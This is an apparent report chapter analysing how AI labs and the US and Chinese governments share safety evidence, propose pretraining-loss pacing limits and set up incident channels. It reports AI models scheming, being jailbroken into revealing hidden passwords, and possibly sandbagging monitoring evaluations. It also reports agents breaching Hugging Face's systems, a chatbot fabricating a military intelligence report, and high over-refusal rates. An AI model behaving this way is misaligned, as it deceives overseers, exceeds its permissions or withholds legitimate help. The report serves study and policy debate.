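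California's law also applies in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models used more than a set amount of computing power. A small laboratory that falls below either limit could release a dangerous model without a framework. OpenAI could still cite that release as a reason to lower its own safeguards.

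## How rival labs exchange evidence and negotiate common limits

The clauses about rivals in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks depend on evidence that neither company can get by reading the other's framework. In 2025 the leading developers began to exchange some of this evidence, and in 2026 they started to discuss limits they might all keep.

### Sharing warnings and testing each other's models

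In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak that also works on OpenAI's models and warns OpenAI, OpenAI can fix the flaw before many attackers find it, but learns nothing about how to build a better model. Cyber defence, the subject of a joint letter from developers in August 2026, suits this kind of exchange because the attackers threaten every company. Reporting a capability is riskier for a lab, because warning competitors that an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack also reveals how much progress the lab has made.

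In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. In one test, researchers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. The two Claude models and o3 never revealed the password.

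The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided false statements but made the models less useful. o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made up more false information. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming (roughly, deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden aim), and Opus 4 schemed more when it had time to reason.

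Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). It rated o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as a ranking. In one group of tests, researchers replayed attacks on Claude that people had found by working on OpenAI's models. An attack fitted to GPT-4o may miss Claude's weaknesses, so Claude's high score on those tests is partly a result of the method. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes.

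The tests also left out most of what a worried competitor would want to know. OpenAI studied how the models tend to behave, but did not attempt full threat models or estimate how likely harm was. It tested Claude through a public interface, and had already released GPT-5 when it published the results. Neither company learned from the tests what the other was training. Even so, each let its main rival publish faults in its current products. OpenAI also found some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios useful, such as those on whistleblowing, because it had not thought to prioritise them.

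### A danger that depends on speed

The 2026 talks about limits grew out of one threat model, recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic called for an option to slow down that would let each developer verify that the others had slowed too. OpenAI gave a different answer that week. The employees' petition on slowing development, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. Dario Amodei signed it, and in September he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

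A limit on pace is a more natural remedy for this danger than for biological misuse. Suppose safety researchers need a year to learn how to monitor each new generation of models, and a new generation arrives every year. If AI then doubles the speed of capability research, four generations arrive in two years, and safety researchers have learned to monitor only two. If AI doubles the speed of safety research as well, they keep up. The argument for slowing down therefore depends either on AI speeding up capability research more than safety research, or on there being other work, such as passing laws, that AI can't speed up much.

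Companies also run automated research internally, often on models that outsiders have never seen, so a limit that applied only at product release could come too late. Rivals who wanted to slow down together would need some measure of internal progress. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) pointed out that after Amodei's essay, nobody had said what that measure should be.

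### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. To calculate it, researchers take minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each correct token, then average the results. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 once and 0.2 once has a loss of (0.22 + 1.61) ÷ 2, or about 0.92. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 2.5, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

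OpenAI tested 13 of its models on code from its own software that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the losses use natural logarithms, a model with a loss of 0.69 typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5.

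Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the newer rate, compared with more than three years at the older one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the acceleration comes from the way OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of unseen text. If the acceleration is real, companies that want a limit between 0.76 and 0.69 have months to agree on it.

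Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The proposal doesn't specify the numerical limit or the milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that it also doesn't say who would judge whether a company had complied.

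Loss is attractive for coordination because it is a number, unlike "meaningful" uplift, and a lab knows it before the later stages of training and well before any release, while there is still time to stop. But no particular loss is known to be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki himself acknowledges that loss is far removed from the tests developers act on, that it doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining, that nobody knows how low it can go, and that labs' figures are hard to compare.

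Losses are hard to compare partly because labs divide up text differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. One lab splits the passage into 25 tokens and reports a loss of 0.8 per token. The other splits it into 20 tokens and reports 1.0. If both reported loss per character, each would report 0.2. A shared test text and a common unit would solve much of this, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could put together such a test fairly easily. Until someone does, rivals can compare only how fast their losses fall.

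The form of a limit affects who would accept it. If each lab promises to let its loss fall by no more than, for example, 0.02 in a year, the leader keeps its lead. In the unequal version of the two-lab example, a laggard facing this preferred to race. A single ceiling on a shared test would let the laggard catch up, which should make it more willing to join, but the leader would have to give up its lead as well as slow down.

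### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded in kind to Pachocki by publishing his own company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

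One drawback is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability, which combines results from many tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
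| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes that, apart from GPT-4.5, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Over that period the models learned to reason at length and became far more useful, but a limit on loss would have captured almost none of that progress.

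Kaplan's next objection is that companies could cheat. At almost no cost, a lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as able. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would be nearly as useful as before, but its measured loss would be infinite, because loss is the negative logarithm of probability and the model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter. Anyone would notice that trick, but a smaller distortion would be harder to spot. At the 2026 rate, raising the measured loss by 0.03 would hide about ten weeks of progress. Auditors could read the training code and try to draw out hidden abilities, but they might still be unable to tell whether a lab that changed its tokens or its training objective had cheated or found a better method.

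A limit on pretraining would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). The training that OpenAI paused in August after the Hugging Face breach was reinforcement learning, which supports Kaplan's view.

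Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data on these with OpenAI and others. All three are closer to the feared harm than loss is, but they are harder to measure reliably. A model that can evade monitoring might deliberately do badly when tested for it, and a company can target the benchmarks that make up a capability index. Rivals would also have to agree on several limits instead of one, and on what happens when a model crosses some of them but not others.

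Neither proposal fully addresses what companies would do while waiting at a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's suggestion that labs might spend the time finding better ways to train. If better algorithms could cut a lab's loss by 0.01 a month during a six-month limit, the lab could train a model whose loss is 0.06 lower once the limit ends, and a spy who stole the algorithms could do so sooner. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would add limits on algorithmic research to prevent it. They also think further training may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

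They still support Pachocki's idea. A temporary delay is harmful overall only if the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good, and companies can improve a weak standard once they have one. This argument seems right about overhang but is less convincing as an answer to Kaplan. If reinforcement learning is the more dangerous route, a limit that diverts work into it could be worse than no limit, and amending the standard later would not undo the damage. The two companies could test this by comparing how often their models misbehave after more and less of each kind of training, which would be easier than testing most disagreements over thresholds such as "significant uplift."

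### Outside access and redacted evidence

Any limit needs someone to check it. Anthropic tried a version of such checking in 2026, when it let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the staff saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power and unreleased models.

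METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It was far from certain, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of its case is based on the capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

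Anthropic's framework sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

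In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed it. A competitor that had read only the August report would have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold. Outside access corrected that impression within three months, which no published framework had done.

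The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed Anthropic to remove anything that was not already public, and allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

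Anthropic's reason is hard to dismiss. Evidence that a method has doubled the speed of research also gives rivals grounds to try it. As with biological weapons, the details that would convince a rival of the danger may also help the rival create it.

An inspector's verdict can still be useful without the evidence behind it if rivals trust the inspector. Suppose Lab A thinks there is only a 40% chance that Lab B is holding back, less than the 50% it needs in the two-lab example. An inspector then visits B and reports that it is holding back. If such inspectors are right 90% of the time, A's confidence rises to 86%. If they are right only 60% of the time, it rises to 50%, which is barely enough. Heavy redaction leaves A unable to judge how reliable the inspector is.

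Some of the secrecy may also have arisen because no lab wanted to publish first. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the unredacted assessment contained Anthropic's pretraining losses, though he had no inside information. OpenAI published its figures 17 days after METR's assessment came out, and Anthropic released its curve 12 days after that. If Calvin was right, Anthropic published something in December that it had withheld in November, and the change was that a rival had already published.

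### A standards body for frontier AI

The companies invited METR in and set the terms of its work. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement based on FINRA, a private body that polices American financial firms. Those firms fund it, and a federal regulator supervises it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the plan. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and technical experts would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. If the tests worked well, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country. Most of the board would be independent, and the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew.

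Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI also want outside oversight but disagree about who should have final authority. Axios compares Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would give a government agency the power from the start to block releases. Altman prefers an American-led international forum, closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries and reward compliance with access to models and markets. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman nonetheless praised Hassabis's idea, as did Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

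Their support does not show that they share Hassabis's view of the danger. In June the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Even a company that thought the risks were exaggerated would have had good reason to want a predictable examiner.

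Hassabis hoped to have the Standards Authority for Frontier AI running before the end of 2026. In early December it was still only a plan, and Meta, Nvidia and developers of open models objected to the direction the industry's leaders were taking.

Testing before release would also be a poor check on recursive self-improvement. METR needed eleven weeks to reach an uncertain judgment about one company, and Hassabis's examiners would have at most 30 days. More importantly, a lab can use an unreleased model to speed up its research for months. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. To support a pacing agreement, a standards body would need access to those models, a shared test of loss or capability, and the authority to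 decide when a safety milestone had been met.

### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn some of them, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or cut output, without weighing their benefits. Two labs that agreed to stop training at a certain loss would be agreeing to withhold a better product from their customers. They could ask a court to consider the benefits, but safety is a difficult defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Customers who win such cases can recover three times their damages.

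A company is free to adopt a limit on its own, even if it expects others to do the same. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan this way, with each lab using the measure individually, which is the legally safer version. But a lab in an assurance game will hold back only if it is confident that its rival will too, and the messages that create this confidence are also evidence of an agreement. The most strategically effective conditional promise says exactly what a company will do if its competitors do the same, which also makes it very clear evidence for a prosecutor.

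Exchanging warnings carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that companies were unlikely to violate antitrust law by sharing technical information about cyber threats if they designed the exchange properly. This supports the kind of sharing that the Frontier Model Forum's members had agreed to, but it offers less support to labs that want to tell one another when they will train their next model.

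Companies and governments have several ways around the antitrust obstacle. The simplest is for Congress to impose the limit, since the companies would then not need an agreement with each other. American law also protects competitors who lobby the government together, so the labs can jointly ask for such a limit with little antitrust risk. A business review letter from the Justice Department would be quicker. The companies would describe their plan and the department would say whether it currently intends to challenge it, though the letter would not stop a customer from suing. A 1993 law on joint research, which Congress extended to standards bodies in 2004, requires courts to weigh the benefits of registered projects and can reduce triple damages to actual damages. It would suit a shared test better than a shared limit. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence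 against antitrust claims if they join voluntary agreements under government supervision.

Congress could also pass an exemption for pacing alone. It would be safest if it covered only one measured limit, expired after a set time, required an independent judge, and did not protect discussions of prices or customers. Even then, the leading companies would be best placed to write the limit, and they would have a strong incentive to choose a level that suits them and hampers newcomers. European law raises a similar problem, although it allows some agreements that benefit consumers and do not eliminate competition.

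### What the companies have agreed

The agreement with the most signatories is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Basu summarises its terms as press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

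Labs can cite the accord in support of later proposals. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Altman pointed out that the labs had agreed in the accord to establish standards and best practices, and suggested that discussing perplexity could help with this. The common limits, Kaplan's wider set of measures and the standards authority were all still proposals in early December, so no lab could have held back a model to comply with a common limit.

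The talks changed what the companies disclosed. Pachocki wrote that publishing the loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. OpenAI therefore gave up something of value before it had any assurance that others would follow. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Anthropic did so four days later, in a form that let rivals compare the slope of its curve but not its level. We would expect rivals to share evidence in this way if a shared threat model were helping, though doing so is a much smaller step than delaying a product.

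Other decisions from the same months are mixed evidence. Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could be expensive for OpenAI's investors, but he did not make it conditional on what rivals did. On the day OpenAI signed the accord, it also launched a range of products designed to let AI work for longer with less supervision.

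## What the United States and China have agreed about AI danger

None of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September is Chinese, so a limit that bound only them would not restrain the Chinese competitors that American executives mention most often when explaining why they can't slow down. The US and Chinese governments would have to address that problem. Each has published an account of the dangers it fears from AI, and since 2023 they have included some of them in joint or matching statements.

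### Two written accounts

China's fullest official account of AI danger is its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which specialists and companies drew up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It covers flaws in the technology, dangers in how people use it, and wider effects on society. One passage describes how a model trained on broad scientific material could give terrorists knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Another describes how AI could suddenly become much more capable, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control.

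The nearest American equivalent is *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It warns that the most powerful models may soon create new national security risks through cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and it directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models for these risks. It says developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and proposes research on making AI easier to understand and control. But it does not describe an AI system escaping human control.

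| Danger | China's framework | The American plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Terrorists gain knowledge from models | New national security risk to test for |
| Cyberattack | AI makes attacks easier | New national security risk to test for |
| Loss of control | AI copies itself and seeks power | Research on control, no account of the danger |
| Open models | Flaws spread and criminals adapt the models | Mostly an advantage to encourage |
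| The other country's AI | – | Back doors, censorship and foreign influence |
| False information | A risk to users and public opinion | Removed from federal risk guidance, apart from concern about faked evidence |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | A risk to society | – |

The two governments agree most closely about the danger of people using AI to build weapons or break into computers, as the companies do in their frameworks. Both texts are much less detailed than Shanghai AI Laboratory's six-stage account, so officials could accept both without agreeing on which stage a safeguard should block.

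The United States and China differ over who might cause the harm. The American plan treats Chinese models as a danger in themselves. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, with a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A Chinese official could accept that result and ask for help fixing the flaw, while an American official could use it to argue that nobody should buy Chinese models. The first version of China's framework, published in 2024, listed other countries' export restrictions among the risks of AI because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. The American plan recommends enforcing those restrictions more strictly.

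American policy has since become more cautious than the plan. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes a pre-release review of new models that is nominally voluntary but forceful in practice. It also notes that models from both countries, including Google's Gemini and Kimi K3 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, acted outside the limits of safety tests in the summer of 2026.

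### From Bletchley to Beijing

The first text both countries accepted was the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits. In 2024 China co-sponsored a UN resolution proposed by the United States on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored one proposed by China on helping poorer countries develop the technology.

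Officials from the two countries held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that both sides called the meeting constructive. But the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. China saw the talks more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier talks on climate.

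The most specific agreement followed in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It sets one rule for one decision, and the leaders did not have to agree on how an automated system might fail. Both sides probably gave up little, since neither country is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and neither offered the other a way to check its launch systems.

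The rule also leaves out much of what AI might do before a leader decides. An AI system could interpret radar data, judge that an attack was under way and recommend a response, and a president with minutes to decide might accept it. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, partly because AI could have benefits there, and wants the two countries to find red lines both can accept.

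Official talks on AI then stopped for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found this remarkable given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents. China signed the Paris AI summit declaration in February 2025, but the United States did not.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said the two countries needed to promote AI's development as well as improve its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the summit, the two governments also used the phrase "strategic stability" to describe their whole relationship. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by it. The American and Soviet governments also disagreed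 about the phrase's meaning in the 1980s.

### The Security Council and a rival organisation

On 23 September 2026, the day Xi arrived in the United States, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Under his plan, governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

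Clément Delangue of Hugging Face gave the council a different account of the danger. He sees a bigger risk in a few companies and countries controlling AI than in AI becoming very powerful. When OpenAI's agents broke into his company's systems that summer, his staff first tried to defend them with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so they used an open Chinese model instead. His experience counts against a simple rule that closed models are safer than open ones.

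Pakistan's foreign minister wanted people to keep control of AI, but also warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this warning as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organisation in July 2025, three days after the American plan called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. For its members, one danger is being left without the technology, and a common slowdown led by the leading companies could make that worse.

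The same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy unchanged and that China's position was the same. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Chinese government had been calling for common international rules since at least the summer, so Trump's description of its position was at best incomplete.

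### One agreement under two names

American and Chinese officials had by then discussed AI in private. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for eight hours, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). Greer kept chip controls off the agenda, although Fudan University had expected in May that talks run by the trade teams would turn to export controls. Leaving out chip controls made it easier to agree on incidents, but also set aside the American policy that China most wanted to change.

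The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each describes plans for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel between the two governments for incidents. The White House calls these the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text uses "AI" in both places. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and China expected it in November.

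The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump prefers the new term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) does not mention any such agreement or use the term. The Chinese foreign ministry used it in November, but only when reporting what Trump had said.

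Neither government has published a definition. The 2025 statement uses "superintelligence" in its usual, narrow sense, but the White House seems to use the word for AI in general. Under the narrow sense, no incident so far would count as an SI incident, because no existing system is superintelligent, whereas under the White House's sense a chatbot's bad advice might count. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary is meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

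### A channel without a public threshold

Bessent had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Commentators compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that the governments had not explained which incidents were serious enough to report or what each would tell the other. On 17 November, two days before the next summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still didn't know the threshold for an alert, who would staff the channel, or what either government should do after receiving an alert. By contrast, the Year 2000 centre had a building, a staff and a closing date before it opened.

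The threshold matters because a government may draw conclusions from silence. Suppose a Chinese AI system breaks into the computers of American hospitals. Analysts in Washington think there is a 70% chance it was an accident and a 30% chance it was a deliberate attack, which Beijing would not report. If they believe Beijing reports 90% of such accidents, and they hear nothing, their estimate of the chance of an attack should rise to 81%. But if Beijing's threshold doesn't cover break-ins at hospitals, the estimate should stay at 30%. Two governments with different thresholds could therefore misread each other more badly with a channel than without one.

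If Beijing would disguise half of its deliberate attacks as accidents, an alert would lower the probability that an incident was an attack only from 30% to 19%. The channel would work best if the two countries could also exchange technical evidence, such as records of what the system had done. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

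Another difficulty, raised by the commentator Wang Zhiyuan in Huxiu's article, is who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. If the United States alone set the standard, it could demand that China explain events that the United States would not report itself. China wants the obligations to be equal. A simple solution would be a short list of events that both countries must report, such as an AI system entering another country's power grid or hospital network without permission, whatever its developer intended.

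The channel might have to deal with cases like one from the spring. CNN reported on 18 September that an American special operations analyst had used an AI chatbot during the conflict with Iran to examine a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops prepared to board. A senior analyst then reread the report and found it baseless, and the military cancelled the operation. CNN had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

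Wang notes that the New York talks began two days after the story appeared and that the two governments announced the channel within eight days. The story can't explain the dialogue, because Trump and Xi had agreed on it in May, but it may have made the channel more urgent. Neither government has connected the story to the channel. It is also unclear whether the channel would cover such a case. The United States would have had to tell China that its software had misidentified a Chinese ship, which would have revealed something about how it gathers intelligence. At the September summit the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and such a case might fit better there.

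### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out what the United States wanted from the next meeting. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The exchange would be a useful step towards the common tests that experts in the two countries still lack. China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither subject.

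Trump and Xi met on 19 November while attending the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. At the summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump did accept that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He could reject global regulation and still accept an alert channel between the two governments, and a president who dislikes international bodies may prefer to deal with one rival directly.

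AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". He considered this one of the main achievements of the trip. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention an agreement on military decisions or describe any new safety mechanism, so the two governments' published accounts left the questions about the incident channel open.

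If Xi did agree, the promise is much wider than the one in Lima because it covers conventional weapons, but it is also vaguer. Bessent referred once to "any" military decision and twice to "major" actions or operations, and these would lead to very different rules for a drone that chooses its own target. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". In the cargo ship case, people were involved at every stage, from the analyst who asked the question to the officers who ordered the aircraft into the air, so the operation would have satisfied the rule as Bessent described it. One person prevented it by checking the evidence. A rule that required someone to verify an AI system's factual claims before troops move would address that danger much more directly.

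### Whose AI is dangerous

In the same interview, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Both governments list AI-enabled cyberattacks as a threat, but Bessent treats Chinese models as part of that threat and an American lead as the remedy. A government that holds this view can fully agree with a joint warning and still want its companies to go faster.

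The same conflict exists over chips. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose expertise the United States would need for any exchange of testing methods. Commerce is therefore responsible for both the most promising form of cooperation and the policy that Beijing resents most. On 8 September, American agencies had also accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. The Chinese government objected but still came to the talks, which suggests that it sees some value in them despite the continuing pressure.

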